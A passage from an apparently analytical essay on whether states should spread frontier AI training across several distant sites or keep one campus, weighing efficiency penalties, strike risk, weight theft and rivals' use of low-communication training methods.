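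The trainer remains tightly coupled, and a strike on its site would halt all updates. But it needs only part of the project's chips, so a state could prepare a second site to take over and regularly send it copies of the optimizer state. Theft may be the bigger drawback. Prime Intellect could give the weights to strangers because it intended to publish its model, but a government would have to guard every site that generated attempts.

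A slowdown measured in pretraining overstates the slowdown of the whole project, because only part of the work is tightly coupled. Suppose pretraining and other tightly coupled work take 40% of a project's time, and the rest runs equally well at distant sites. A 26% slowdown in the tightly coupled work would then slow the whole project by about 10%, and a 5% slowdown would slow it by 2%.

### What could make dispersal slower again

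The shift to mixture-of-experts models has already made synchronization between sites slower. Developers choose these models because they learn more from the same computation, but training them across sites requires sending more data. In Epoch AI's design, the sites would take about 220 milliseconds to exchange gradients for a mixture-of-experts model. An ordinary model with 4 trillion parameters would need about as much computation per token, but the exchange would take about 35 milliseconds.

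A new design that worked only within a single site would be a bigger setback for dispersed training. If it halved the computation needed to reach a given capability, a state with one large campus would finish in half the time, while a state with 23 small sites would probably do better to keep its old design. Dispersal would then double the length of the run, regardless of network bandwidth. Reinforcement learning could also become more tightly coupled if, for example, developers found that models learned much faster when their weights changed every few seconds.

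Faster chips have a similar effect. If the chips in Epoch AI's design were twice as fast and the batch stayed the same size, each step would take 2.4 seconds, and the largest possible slowdown would rise from 4.6% to about 9%. The network has to improve as quickly as the chips to keep the slowdown constant.

### Why a lower penalty does not settle the choice

The table shows the break-even strike probability for a 100-day run at each of three slowdowns: the 26% used earlier and the two smaller ones from the example of partly coupled work. As before, *D* is the extra delay from a strike on a single campus.

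| Slowdown | *D* = 60 days | *D* = 173 days | *D* = 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 43% | 15% | 7.1% |
| 10% | 17% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| 2% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Dispersal looks steadily more attractive further down a column. But better algorithms may also move a state to a column further left, because a government that has lost its only campus can put replacement chips to work much sooner if its software runs over ordinary links and mixed hardware. If new methods cut the slowdown from 26% to 10% and *D* from 180 days to 60, the break-even probability rises slightly, from 14% to 17%. The state would lose less whether it dispersed or kept a single campus and relied on a quick recovery.

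A rival can use the same methods, since researchers publish most of them, and some rivals would gain more than the leader. Suppose a follower has 60% of its chips on its largest campus and the rest scattered around the country, and a run would take 100 days with all of them in one place. Training on the largest campus alone would take 167 days. Using every chip would take 126 days if dispersal adds 26% to the training time, and 110 days if it adds 10%. A leader that already has all its chips on one campus gains no speed from the smaller penalty, so its lead shrinks. Sabotaging the follower also becomes harder, because its training no longer depends on one campus.

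A project can adopt a new algorithm within weeks or months, but a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. A government choosing locations in late 2026 therefore has to predict the efficiency penalty of dispersal in 2028 or later, for models much larger than any in these experiments. Once the sites are built, it cannot divide a single campus if a better method for dispersed training appears, or combine many sites if a new design favors a single cluster.

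A mixed layout reduces the harm from either mistake. A state could build one site large enough to train a competitive model alone and several smaller ones in other regions. In normal times, the smaller sites would generate synthetic data and attempts for reinforcement learning. Training would lose little speed, because the tightly coupled work would stay at the large site. If that site were destroyed, the others would already hold the weights and could continue training more slowly, using the best low-communication method available by then.
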